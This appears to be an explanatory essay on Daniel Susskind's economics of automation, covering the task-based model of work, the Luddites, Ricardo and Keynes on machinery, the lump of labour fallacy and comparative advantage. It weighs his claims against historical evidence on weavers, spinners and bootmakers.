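# Daniel Susskind on the history of automation anxiety and the end of the Age of Labour

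## What does Susskind mean by the Age of Labour?

Daniel Susskind is a British economist who studies how technology changes work. He is a research professor at King's College London and Professor of Business at Gresham College, which has offered free public lectures in London for more than 400 years. Before his doctorate at Oxford, he advised the British government, first in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and then in 10 Downing Street. His first book, *The Future of the Professions* (2015), written with his father, Richard Susskind, argued against the then common view that automation threatened manual workers but not lawyers, doctors and accountants. *A World Without Work* (2020) extended the discussion to the whole labour market. Susskind returned to the subject in his 2025–26 Gresham lectures and in *What Should My Children Do?*, a book for parents published in September 2026.

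Automation anxiety is the recurring fear that new machines will leave people without enough work. Susskind (2025), in *The Economics of Work and Technology*, traces it from the Luddites, the machine-breakers of the Industrial Revolution, to the protesters who have set fire to driverless cars in San Francisco. He argues that the fear of mass unemployment has been wrong every time so far, and that when work did run short, technology was not the cause. He wants to know why the fear has been wrong, because the reason might not be permanent.

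### Tasks instead of jobs

Susskind thinks we should ask which tasks a machine can do, rather than the usual question of whether it will take somebody's job. A solicitor drafts contracts, looks up precedents, calms clients and argues in front of a judge. A program that drafts contracts takes over only one of those tasks. The effect on the solicitor then depends on how much demand there is for the others.

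Economists came to this view fairly late. At the end of the twentieth century, most of them held that technological change was "skill-biased". The number of educated workers had grown for decades after the war, which should have lowered their pay relative to everyone else's, but it had risen instead. Economists explained this by arguing that computers needed skilled people to run them, so demand for such people had grown even faster than the supply.

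The model behind this answer describes the whole economy with a single equation, in outline Y = F(A_L × L, A_H × H). Y is output, L and H are the numbers of low-skilled and high-skilled workers, and the two A's measure how productive technology makes each group. An invention can only raise one or both of the A's. Each group's wage equals what one more worker in that group would add to output, and the two groups are complements in the model, so anything that makes engineers more productive also makes an extra cleaner worth more. The gap between their wages can widen, but as Susskind (2021) points out in *Technological Unemployment*, an invention can't lower either group's wage, because the equation doesn't include machines that do workers' tasks in their place.

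But real wages fell for large groups, including Americans without a college degree. In many countries, the workers who lost ground were in the middle of the skill range, a group the model did not include.

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane split the equation in two, so that people and machines perform tasks, and the tasks combine to make goods. This puts workers and machines in competition. Suppose a machine begins to keep accounts more cheaply than clerks can. Firms stop paying clerks to do it, and the clerks look for other tasks. Their arrival pushes down pay for those tasks unless demand for them has grown enough to absorb the newcomers. Wages may fall or rise, depending on the size of these effects, whereas the older model had ruled out a fall. The new model also explained the squeezed middle, because mid-level jobs such as clerical work contained a lot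 of routine activity that programmers could write down as rules.

### Two forces, and three ways the helpful one works

When work is analysed as a set of tasks, a new machine has two effects. The substituting force displaces people from particular tasks and lowers demand for their work. The complementing force raises demand for people at tasks that nobody has automated. Total demand for human work rises or falls depending on which force is larger. Other economists draw the same distinction in different words. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, for instance, call the first a "displacement effect" and break the second into several parts.

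Susskind attributes centuries of misplaced anxiety to people seeing the substituting force and missing or underrating the complementing one. The complementing force is easy to miss because a weaver who loses a task to a loom can see the loom, while the new demand for labour may appear years later, in another town and another trade. Susskind divides the complementing force into three channels.

**The productivity effect** helps people who stay in their line of work. Speaking at the Oxford Martin School in January 2020, Susskind gave the examples of a taxi driver who uses a sat-nav on unfamiliar roads and an architect who uses design software to attempt bigger and more complex buildings. Chace notes in *Technological unemployment and economists* that the design software also put draughtsmen out of work. If productivity gains reach customers as lower prices or better quality, they may buy more,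 which raises demand for the people who do the remaining tasks.

The best-known case is the cash machine, which Susskind lists among the modern technologies that did not bring mass worklessness. American banks began to install cash machines in the 1970s. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2016) drew on work by the economist James Bessen to report that their number quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000. The number of bank tellers still rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of all American workers fell.

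Teller jobs survived largely because banks opened more branches. Figures in ATM Marketplace, a trade publication, show that an average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. That made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent. The tasks left to the tellers also became more valuable to the banks. Together, the changes in staffing and branch numbers leave urban teller numbers at roughly 93 per cent of their starting level, which suggests the new branches nearly offset the loss over those years. Cash machines were only partly responsible for the new branches, since a wave of deregulation in the same period also allowed banks to open more.

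The number of bank tellers has fallen since 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* page puts it at 339,200 in 2025, nearly 40 per cent below the 2010 figure, and projects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035. An essay summarised in Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs but the iPhone did* attributes the decline to the smartphone. Cash machines had kept up the demand for tellers by making branches cheaper to run, but banking apps let customers stay at home, so banks need fewer branches. The textbook example of the complementing force therefore held for about thirty years but no longer does. This doesn't refute Susskind's account of the past, which concerns demand for work across the whole economy rather than in any one occupation. But people who still cite tellers as proof that automation creates jobs are using evidence that is about fifteen years out of date.

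**The bigger-pie effect**, in which the pie is the economy, works through income. Higher productivity makes a country richer, richer people buy more of everything, and somebody has to perform the tasks needed to produce what they buy. Unlike the productivity effect, it can therefore create work in other trades for people whose own trade has gone. The British economy is more than a hundred times the size it was three centuries ago. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, has recalled that when he was an undergraduate at MIT in the 1970s, people were considered stupid if they thought automation would use up the jobs and clever if they understood that more output meant more income and so more demand.

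**The changing-pie effect** is a change in what the economy produces and how. British agriculture employed 3.2 million people in 1860 and employs about 380,000 now, a fall of 88 per cent. Manufacturing has only 40 per cent of the workers it had in 1948. If the British had kept wanting the same things in the same proportions, made in the same ways, it is hard to see where all those people would have found work. Instead they came to want other things, and the economy moved from farms to factories and then to offices. Susskind cites with approval Autor's point that no farmer in 1900 could have foreseen how many people would one day work in healthcare, finance, information technology or hospitality.

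Farming is a better example than the cash machine in one respect, because the substituting force prevailed almost completely within a single industry but was outweighed in the economy as a whole. But the change took more than a century and a half. The totals for 1860 and today don't show how a particular farmhand fared after the threshing machine arrived, or whether the better job went to him or to his grandchildren.

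Each of the three channels also depends on what Susskind calls the superiority assumption, that people are the better choice for whatever new tasks come up.

### The Age of Labour and two kinds of technological unemployment

Susskind uses "Age of Labour" for the period in which the complementing force has outweighed the substituting force, so that there has always been enough demand for the work people do. It began with modern economic growth about three centuries ago, and in his view it has not ended yet. On the website of the festival HowTheLightGetsIn, he also describes it as an age in which paid work is the foundation of society, and predicts that it will stop being viable. The two senses are connected, because a society can rely on wages to share out its income only while nearly everyone can earn a wage.

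Susskind's definition concerns the total demand for human work, so it allows for ruined weavers, emptied mining towns and decades of poor pay, provided that demand held up overall. In the lectures, he reasons that because work did not run out, the complementing force must have been the stronger of the two. This is a reasonable way to describe the past, but alone it gives no reason to expect that force to remain stronger next year.

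John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in 1930 for what happens when technology saves labour faster than people find new uses for it. Susskind thinks the phrase covers two different problems, which he distinguishes by what has happened to the balance.

In frictional technological unemployment, the complementing force is still stronger than the substituting force. There is enough work, but displaced people cannot or will not take it up. Some lack the skills, the obstacle politicians usually have in mind when they call for more education. Some live in the wrong place, which still matters despite early predictions that the internet would make location irrelevant. Others feel that the available jobs conflict with their identity. Half of South Korea's unemployed are graduates, and Susskind suggests that part of the reason may be reluctance to take badly paid work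 they did not study for. He also cites American men who have lost factory jobs and, by some accounts, would rather not work than take jobs held mostly by women, such as nursing or teaching small children. Frictional unemployment can occur within the Age of Labour. In his 2020 talk at the Oxford Martin School, Susskind expected it to be the main problem in almost every economy for the next decade or so.

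Structural technological unemployment begins when the balance tips the other way. There is then not enough work at a wage worth accepting, and retraining everybody or moving them to the right city would not create more. Susskind treats worse jobs and scarcer jobs as points on one scale, though many people find it easy to imagine technology causing the first and hard to imagine it causing the second. As demand for someone's work falls, so does the pay on offer, until at some point that person prefers not to work. Wages and job security could therefore fall a long way before the unemployment figures showed much.

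Susskind's thesis is that the Age of Labour is likely to end in this second way, and slowly. He expects task encroachment, in which machines gradually take on more types of task, to reduce the demand for human work over the twenty-first century until too little remains to give well-paid employment to everyone who wants it. He does not forecast a day when machines do everything, or a sudden wave of dismissals, so the title *A World Without Work* overstates his thesis. Some work will survive because machines can't do it, because automating it isn't profitable, or because customers want a person. Murnane (2026), in *Guiding Kids to Adapt to a Future With AI*, his review of *What Should My Children Do?*, reports that Susskind even expects care work, teaching, nursing and the arts to gain value if AI becomes generally as capable as people, because customers are partly paying for a human being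 to do the work.

Susskind seems to have become a little less certain over the years. In 2020 he said there would not be enough well-paid work for everyone in this century. In the lecture *A World Without Work*, which shares its title with his book, Susskind (2026) calls structural technological unemployment possible but does not call it inevitable, though he still describes the end of work as "not with a bang, but a withering". He thinks a country would be in serious difficulty even if only 15 to 20 per cent of people could not find sufficiently well-paid work.

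## Were the Luddites and Keynes wrong about machines and work?

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery, usually at night, between 1811 and 1813. The attacks began among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire and spread to the cotton towns of Lancashire and to Yorkshire, where croppers finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears. The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a worker who had supposedly smashed a knitting machine decades earlier but probably never existed.

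The croppers objected to the new shearing machines because the machines did their job. The stocking-makers objected to how employers had begun to use the knitting frame, which was more than two hundred years old, William Lee having built the first one in 1589. Hosiers were selling cheap stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth, hiring people who had never served an apprenticeship, and paying less for finished work. Schneider and Vipond (2023) review the history of such protests in *The Past and Future of Work*. They are persuaded by the view that machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that removed skill and brought in factory discipline, and did not oppose invention in general.

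Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. The attacks mostly stopped after that, though farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the same way around 1830.

### Susskind's double verdict

In *Automation Anxiety*, the opening lecture of his Gresham series, Susskind (2025) argues that the Luddites were wrong about the number of jobs but right about what was happening to them. He uses a chart of British unemployment from 1760 to 1900, in which the rate rises and falls but he sees no lasting mass unemployment caused by technology. However, he says that pay lagged far behind productivity, the quality of work declined, and crafts such as hand weaving lost their standing, while a small number of factory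 owners gained enormous wealth and political influence. He therefore thinks people are wrong to use "Luddite" as an insult.

Susskind's emphasis has changed since 2020. The first chapter of his book *A World Without Work*, "A History of Misplaced Anxiety", begins with earlier machine-breakers, such as the neighbours who wrecked James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and then his furniture. In the book, he asked readers to take the spirit of such fears seriously, if not always their substance. In the lecture, he defends part of the substance and calls a narrow focus on the number of jobs unhelpful. His reading list for the lecture includes *Power and Progress*, a history by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that came out after his own book and may have influenced the change.

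Susskind still describes mass unemployment as the Luddites' "primary fear". That fits the croppers better than the Nottinghamshire stocking-makers, whose grievances were largely those in the second half of his verdict, so he may be faulting some Luddites for a prediction they never made.

### What an unemployment rate leaves out

The economic historian Ben Schneider points out in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that Britain has no national unemployment statistics for the period around 1811, so any unemployment series that starts in 1760 is a reconstruction. For the later nineteenth century, historians rely largely on returns from trade unions, which had few women or unskilled labourers as members. These returns can show a slump among engineers or shipbuilders, but they are much less likely to show that a farm labourer's wife had lost her winter spinning work. If she gave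 up looking for work, she wouldn't count as unemployed under the modern definition either.

The answer also depends on what counts as technological unemployment. In *What is Technological Unemployment*, Küsters and Schneider (2025) examined 153 articles that use the term in twelve leading economics journals and found that most definitions were brief and imprecise. An economist who looks for a rise in the national unemployment rate and one who looks for job losses in a single trade can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Küsters and Schneider want economists to state how long the unemployment lasts and whether it affects a person, an occupation or sector, or the whole economy.

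In those terms, Susskind's chart is evidence against permanent technological unemployment across the whole economy, which is close to what he calls structural technological unemployment. It can't show what happened within a trade, even a very large one, whose members were short of work for decades.

### Weavers, spinners and bootmakers

Most handloom cotton weavers kept their jobs for years after the power loom arrived, but they became very poor. MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026) summarises the figures that Acemoglu and Johnson use. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker, but by 1820 he earned 25 per cent less. Weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling. Yet the number of handloom weavers did not start to drop until the 1830s.

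Some weavers stayed in the trade because they hated the factories, where the work was dangerous and someone else set the hours. Others had nowhere to go. For the first two decades of the century, the cotton factories grew too slowly to take in many weavers, and Lancashire had no other booming industry. Spinning, the closest trade, was already done by machine. The complementing force was too weak, or too far away, to help them. The unemployment rate would show little of this, because a man weaving for a quarter of his old pay still counts as employed.

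The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers, so the machines had replaced only part of the trade when pay collapsed. Cheap machine-spun yarn had earlier made weaving well paid, and the newcomers drawn by that pay must have added to the competition.

Other workers did not do well in these years either. According to the MIT Stone Center, real wages across Britain were largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s, while cotton grew from 1 per cent of the economy in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent by 1813. ITIF, a Washington think tank that campaigns for innovation, disputes this pessimistic account in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It cites research finding that workers' material gains after 1820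 were larger than even optimists had claimed, and that labour's share of national income changed little between 1820 and 1870. But both findings begin in 1820, so they don't contradict the decades of flat wages before then.

The hand spinners are a harder case for Susskind, because their work disappeared. Around 1770, spinning yarn at home on a wheel probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming. Schneider estimates that it employed about 700,000 people, or 8 per cent of the population, nearly all of them women and children. Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised spinning productivity more than a hundredfold, first in cotton and later in wool and flax.

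Schneider had no statistics, so he compared what people wrote about women's work at different dates. His working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), draws over 2,200 observations from more than 200 sources. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found plenty of work for women, with spinning in more than half of the places he covered. In 1797 another investigator, Frederick Eden, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief published the answers of 1,563 parishes to its questions about employment. Of these parishes, 14 per cent reported no work for women and another 34 per cent reported little or irregular work. Some of the same parishes were among the 19 per cent that said the work was seasonal.

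Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 survey. More than 40 per cent of them had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in 1834. By then, half had little or only irregular work for women.

Schneider can't determine from these sources how many women were out of work. Much else changed in the countryside over those sixty years, including rapid population growth and a long slump in farming after 1815, so spinning machines may not explain the lack of work in every parish. But a number of parishes blamed the loss of spinning unprompted, and the factories provided far less work than had been lost. In 1851 less than 1 per cent of the population worked in the new textile jobs, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider estimates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed to find a different kind of work. Some surely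 did, but he finds widespread unemployment and underemployment from the 1780s until at least the mid-1830s.

Many economists and economic historians, including the Nobel laureate Joel Mokyr, have doubted that technology ever caused job losses on this scale or for as long as fifty years, which is longer than most working lives. Schneider thinks they overlooked the spinners partly because these were women who combined several kinds of work and left few records. His evidence is compatible with Susskind's claim that technology has never left Britain permanently short of work, since the economy later employed far more people than in 1770. But it counts heavily against the stronger claim that technology was never the reason work ran short.

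Mechanisation went much better for the bootmakers. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, noted that nobody had measured how many workers the new machines replaced. She did so for bootmaking, using more than 170 million individual records from the censuses of 1851 to 1911 to sort bootmakers by the tasks they performed. In the late 1850s manufacturers adapted the sewing machine to heavy leather, and a worker using the new methods could make more than four times as much as one working by hand. According to her results, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs took their place. Few existing bootmakers lost their jobs, and the old crafts shrank because young men stopped entering them.

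Cheaper boots sold in larger numbers, which kept up the demand for people to make them. Craft bootmakers had worked all over England, but nearly half of the new jobs were in two counties, Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, according to Platypus Economics' *What Victorian Bootmakers Can Teach*. The number of people in England also roughly doubled in those sixty years, so a trade whose numbers held steady employed a much smaller share of the population. Vipond believes the slow pace of change mattered because it let older men finish their careers in the old trade.

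Workers pushed out of a trade by machines often took worse jobs. In *The Effects of Worker Displacement During the Industrial Revolution*, Bengtsson and Poignant (2023) followed Swedish ironworkers through linked census records and found that those who lost their jobs ended up in occupations that paid around 10 per cent less than the occupations of ironworkers who kept their jobs. Schneider and Vipond similarly report that after automatic switching arrived in the early twentieth century, many American telephone operators moved to lower-paying jobs or left paid work altogether.

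### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential British economist of the Luddites' time, came to share part of their view. In 1819 he told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he accepted that workers had sound economic reasons to fear machines.

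Ricardo's argument depends on where the money for a machine comes from. He thought of wages as a fund that employers advance to workers. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 is available to employ labour. Each year his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine. By the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He is as rich as before, but after taking his usual £2,000 profit he has only £5,500 left to employ labour. That is £7,500 less than before, and the people it used to support are now surplus.

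The capitalist loses nothing by this, so he has no reason to hold back. Ricardo concluded that a country's net income (roughly profits and rents) could rise while the gross output that supports workers fell. He allowed that the loss could be temporary, since employers could later rebuild the fund. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad and the demand for labour would fall further.

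Historians disagree about what changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson credit his time on a parliamentary committee on poor relief, where he learned what power looms had done to the weavers. Others credit the writings of his friend Thomas Malthus or a pamphlet by the economist John Barton. Küsters and Schneider present all three explanations without choosing one. Barton's influence may be the best explanation, since Ricardo had privately acknowledged it by April 1821, according to a biography they cite.

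### Keynes's forecasts for 2030

A century later, Keynes took up the same worry. He tried out his ideas in talks at Winchester College and Cambridge in 1928 and published them as *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* in 1930, a year into the Depression. He defined technological unemployment as unemployment caused by labour-saving "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour", so the problem should disappear if the new uses catch up. Keynes expected it to pass, calling it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

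Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, says that Keynes "coins" the term "technological unemployment", but in his 2020 book he says that Keynes popularised it. The book's account is safer, because Küsters and Schneider found the term in an article that the American economist Sumner Slichter published in the *New Republic* in February 1928. They can't rule out that Keynes used it in his talks that year, because no text of the talks survives in print. Slichter was more pessimistic than Keynes. Writing twenty months before the Wall Street crash, he thought that business cycles were coming under control and that technological unemployment would be permanent.

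Keynes predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high as in 1930, which requires growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. Most people around him expected decline, but he was right. Income per head in Britain and the United States has already grown at least fourfold. He also said the economic problem might be solved within a century, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. The world then fought the largest war in its history, and its population roughly quadrupled.

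Keynes's prediction about machines also held up well. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, perhaps within his own lifetime. This didn't happen before he died in 1946, but British farms and factories have since lost most of their workers.

Keynes was badly wrong about working hours. He suggested that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy people's need for work, but full-time employees in Britain still work more than twice that. People have taken some of their extra leisure as longer retirements, which weekly figures leave out, but not nearly enough to make his forecast right. He expected people to want less work once they had met their absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have, though he conceded that relative needs, such as the desire to feel superior to others,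 might have no limit. People kept buying, and their demand for new goods and services created new uses for labour, which he had said little about.

Susskind first criticises this silence, complaining that Keynes gestures at "revolutionary technical changes" but never explains why new uses for labour might run out. He is largely right, since Keynes gives the idea a single paragraph before moving on to the long run. But Susskind makes Keynes sound more worried than he was. Keynes thought new uses were arriving too slowly in 1930, but did not predict that they would run out against people's wishes. Keynes also offers a partial reason why demand for labour might fall, which is that people will have enough. Susskind instead expects people to keep wanting more and machines to do the work of providing it.

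His second criticism is that Keynes assumed everyone would share in the new prosperity automatically. This is mostly fair. Keynes asks his readers to suppose that "we are all of us, on the average, eight times better off", but an average can rise eightfold while many people gain nothing. When he mentions sharing, he means sharing the remaining work. However, he does expect prosperity to reach some groups before others, and he sees some duty towards those still waiting, saying it will stay reasonable to pursue money for others after one has enough oneself.

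Keynes's essay does not explain how the money would reach workers. A fifteen-hour week can support a household only if hourly pay rises enough to make up for the lost hours, and he gives no reason why employers would raise it that much. The cotton manufacturers of the 1810s made huge profits while their weavers' wages collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this partly to power, since British workers at the time had no legal right to bargain collectively and little political voice to demand a share.

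## Does the lump of labour fallacy answer the fear of automation?

Economists often tell people who fear automation that they have fallen for the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, so any work machines take on must be lost to workers. Susskind agrees that the belief is wrong, but he thinks economists have drawn too much comfort from refuting it.

### A dockyard worker and his washers

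The fallacy's name goes back to David Schloss, who investigated how Victorian employers paid their workers. Susskind says in his talk *3 Myths about the Future of Work* that in 1892 Schloss came across a dock worker who had begun using a machine to make washers, the small discs that go under screws, and felt guilty about being more productive. "I know I am doing wrong," the man said. "I am taking away the work of another man."

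Susskind dates the name slightly too late. Tom Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces it to Schloss's 1891 article "Why Working-Men Dislike Piece-Work", later reprinted in a book. The words were already slang by then. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater* cites "lump o' labour" in an 1843 novel by John Mills, and "lump labour" was a term for subcontracted work on the docks.

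A bigger problem is that any guilt the man felt was about working harder, not about the machine. In Schloss's account, he had moved from a daily wage to piece-work, or payment for each washer, and was making about twice as many as before, presumably on the same boring machine. It isn't certain that he felt guilty at all, because he apparently took his visitor for a trade union investigator and was quick to add that the union had given him permission.

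Schloss did think the fear of hard work and the fear of machinery rested on the same mistake. He argued that anyone who wanted to create jobs by holding back output should give up the steam plough for an iron one, then a wooden one, and finally scratch the ground with their fingers. So the story suits Susskind's purpose, though the washer-maker himself is a poor example of automation anxiety.

### How a lost job can create another

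Suppose a furniture maker buys a machine that saves £100 of labour on every batch of tables, and dismisses a joiner. The firm may pass the £100 to customers as lower prices, keep it as profit or pay it to the remaining workers, but in each case somebody has £100 more to spend. If customers spend it on more tables, the firm needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. If they spend it on restaurant meals, restaurants need more cooks. The joiner eventually finds work in one trade or another, and the country has all the tables it had before plus the extra meals.

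Angry Bear's *The Poverty of Fallasophy* quotes a version of this argument by the journalist Ryan Avent, who also applies it to retirement. He argues that people who retire later don't simply keep jobs from the young, because they go on earning and their spending supports jobs elsewhere.

The argument refutes the idea of a fixed amount of work, but it depends on somebody spending the savings. Angry Bear objects that it relies on Say's law, the doctrine that supply creates its own demand, which Keynes attacked and the Depression discredited. In a slump, people may hold on to the £100 instead of hiring the cook. That is a serious weakness, although a government can offset it by spending more.

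The joiner must also be able to take the new job. Robert Hoxie, an American economist who studied trade unions, accepted in 1917 that his colleagues were right about society as a whole in the long run. But he added that "so far as the workers are concerned, there is no society as a whole", in a passage reprinted in Angry Bear's *Hoxie on "Fixed Group Demand Theory" (the "lump of labor")* (2017). The experience of Lancashire's handloom weavers supports his point.

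Hoxie's complaint concerns what Susskind calls frictional technological unemployment. Susskind's own objection would still hold even if people spent all their money immediately and the joiner could move anywhere and learn any trade.

### More work, but for whom?

Susskind agrees with economists that technological progress increases the amount of work to do, but says they wrongly assume that people will do the added work. He calls this mistake the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM, an Australian magazine for personnel managers, quotes him as saying that "demand for tasks isn't demand for human labor". In the furniture example, the restaurant could meet the extra demand by buying a machine that cooks, so the £100 would still create work, but not for the joiner.

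Economists describe the demand for labour as a "derived" demand, because a restaurant needs a cook only if diners want dinner. Susskind thinks this leaves out the condition that a person must also be the most efficient choice to cook it, which in practice means the cheapest way to cook it to the same standard. All three channels of the complementing force depend on this "superiority assumption".

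The productivity effect depends on it most clearly. Once software can drive a taxi, the satnav that used to help the driver makes the driverless car more useful instead. Human drivers are as good at the job as before, and may be better, but nobody needs to hire them. Susskind compares this to candle-making. A modern craftsman might make candles faster than any earlier candle-maker, but machines make them more cheaply, so his productivity has no effect on the demand for labour.

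The bigger-pie effect has the same gap. Richer people may take more taxis, but extra journeys mean extra drivers only while people do the driving. The changing-pie effect may lead people to want things that nobody can yet imagine, but machines may be the better choice for making those too. Susskind sees a hint of this in the most valuable American companies of different periods. In 1964 the most valuable was the telephone company AT&T, with 758,611 employees. In 2018 it was Apple, with 132,000, and in 2019 Microsoft, with 131,000. Neither firm existed in the 1960s, and much of what they sell would have been hard to imagine then.

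The company figures are weaker evidence than they look. AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and made its own equipment, whereas Apple pays other firms to build its phones, so their payrolls don't cover the same range of tasks. The comparison does show that a hugely valuable new industry need not employ many people directly. But total employment in the United States more than doubled between 1964 and 2018, so the economy as a whole did not need fewer workers.

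Some simple arithmetic makes Susskind's logic clearer. The numbers are only an illustration. Count all the work that an economy needs in units, regardless of whether a person or a machine performs it. Then:

human work = total work × the human share

Suppose an economy starts with 100 units of work and people do 80 per cent of it, or 80 units. Machines then improve, total work triples to 300 units and the human share drops to 30 per cent, so people do 90 units. Anyone who had treated the original 100 units as a fixed lump would have expected human work to fall to 30 units, and economists would have been right to correct them. But if total work then grows to 450 units while the human share falls to 15 per cent, human work drops to 67.5 units, even though there is more work in the economy than ever. People would have needed to keep 20 per cent of it to stay at 90 units.

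A review of *A World Without Work* in the British online magazine UnHerd defends human superiority by comparing AI to a plastic ruler. A ruler lets anybody draw a neat square, which would otherwise take a gifted draughtsman, but the draughtsman could also design a cathedral. The reviewer regards AI as another mindless tool and argues that creativity requires consciousness. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a machine that can do one difficult task will soon do the next. But a customer who wants only a square can still buy a ruler instead of hiring the draughtsman. The reviewer also doubted that AI methods would work in most fields beyond games and pattern recognition, and that doubt looks mistaken now that AI drafts legal arguments and writes code.

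The reviewer then argues that Susskind would have to show that AI has made task encroachment faster than ever before, but that doesn't follow. In the first step of the illustration, the human share shrinks by more than 60 per cent, but total work triples, so human work grows. In the second step, the human share shrinks by only half, but total work also grows by only half, so human work declines. Encroachment could therefore slow down and still end the Age of Labour, if the growth of total work slowed down more. The reviewer is right, however, that Susskind needs evidence that the balance is changing, because under the same equation human work could grow for ever if total work kept growing fast enough.

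### Did anyone believe in a fixed lump?

Walker objects instead that economists never established that the people they were correcting believed in a fixed amount of work. His main concern is work-sharing, the policy of cutting everyone's hours so that more people can have jobs. Economists have routinely dismissed it as an example of the fallacy. But Schloss expressly left the length of the working day out of his argument, and even sympathised with the campaign for an eight-hour day. Walker found three economics dictionaries that defined the fallacy the same way but each gave a different account of what was wrong with it, and none named an authority for the charge.

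Walker also shows how someone could favour shorter hours without believing that the amount of work is fixed. In 1909 the economist Sydney Chapman argued that tired people work badly, so a shorter day can raise what they produce in an hour. Using estimates from the 1960s, Walker calculates that cutting the working week by 10 per cent, from 42 hours to 37.8, would lower each worker's output by only 5.6 per cent. Employers would then need 5.9 per cent more full-time staff to produce as much as before. This step holds output fixed, but Walker expects output to grow as costs per unit fall, prices follow and sales rise, just as they would if the firm had bought a better loom. The productivity gains would take time to arrive, as he admits, while some extra employment costs would come at once.

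Some workers did talk as if the amount of work were fixed. In the 1860s a labourers' lodge in Bradford warned its members that doing double work left others unemployed all year round. That may have been a reasonable description of the building trade in one town, where laying bricks faster didn't increase the number of houses to be built that year. Workers also had reason to hold back because employers often cut the piece rate once people began to earn well. Ricardo's case against machinery rested on a shrinking fund for wages, not on a fixed amount of work.

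Walker's objection therefore weakens the fallacy as a history of what people who feared automation believed, and Susskind perhaps accepts that history too readily. The objection does not weaken his reply, because he expects the total amount of work to keep growing. An economist who accuses him of believing in a fixed lump has misread his view.

### Work for everyone, at what wage?

A stronger objection comes from the theory of comparative advantage, which economists developed to explain trade between countries. It implies that people could keep some work even if machines became better than them at everything.

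In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind (2025) explains comparative advantage by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to someone slower, because every hour he spent on it would take an hour away from far more valuable football. Likewise, it would be wasteful to leave people idle when machines could concentrate on the tasks where their lead is greatest.

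Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 60 reports or teach 12 lessons, while a person can write two reports or teach one lesson. The machine is better at both. But each lesson the machine teaches means five fewer reports, while each lesson the person teaches means only two fewer, so the person should teach.

The teacher's pay depends on the price of machines. If anybody can hire a machine for £60 an hour, a machine-taught lesson costs £5, and a school that cares only about the lesson won't pay a human teacher more than £5 an hour. If the price of a machine falls to £6 an hour, the most the teacher can earn falls to 50p an hour.

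That isn't quite as bad as it sounds, because reports also get cheaper, falling from £1 to 10p each. An hour's teaching still buys five reports, while the teacher could have written only two in that time. But the teacher also has to pay for rent and food. Their cost depends partly on land, which doesn't become more plentiful when machines do, so 50p an hour might not cover them. And if the machine improves until it can teach 30 lessons an hour, an hour of the teacher's work buys only two reports, and the teacher no longer gains from specialising.

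Pay could hold up much better if machines stayed scarce. Susskind points out that robots can already fold laundry more productively than people, but households still hire cleaners because the robots cost too much. A discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same central question of whether AI systems will become so cheap and easy to multiply that paying people no longer makes sense.

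The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, cites comparative advantage among his reasons for expecting more leisure instead of mass unemployment. He may be right, but comparative advantage alone isn't enough to show it. It gives a reason to expect that people will have something useful to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. In some of Susskind's models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. Other economists have built models in which wages rise, and Susskind calls the research inconclusive.

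The theory is also compatible with structural technological unemployment, since a teacher who turns down a job at 50p an hour has no work worth accepting.

### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1952 that he could not see new industries employing everybody who wanted a job. In the early 1980s he compared workers to horses. Horses also did well out of new technology for a long time. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, note that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, while railways and the telegraph spread across the country. After the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960.

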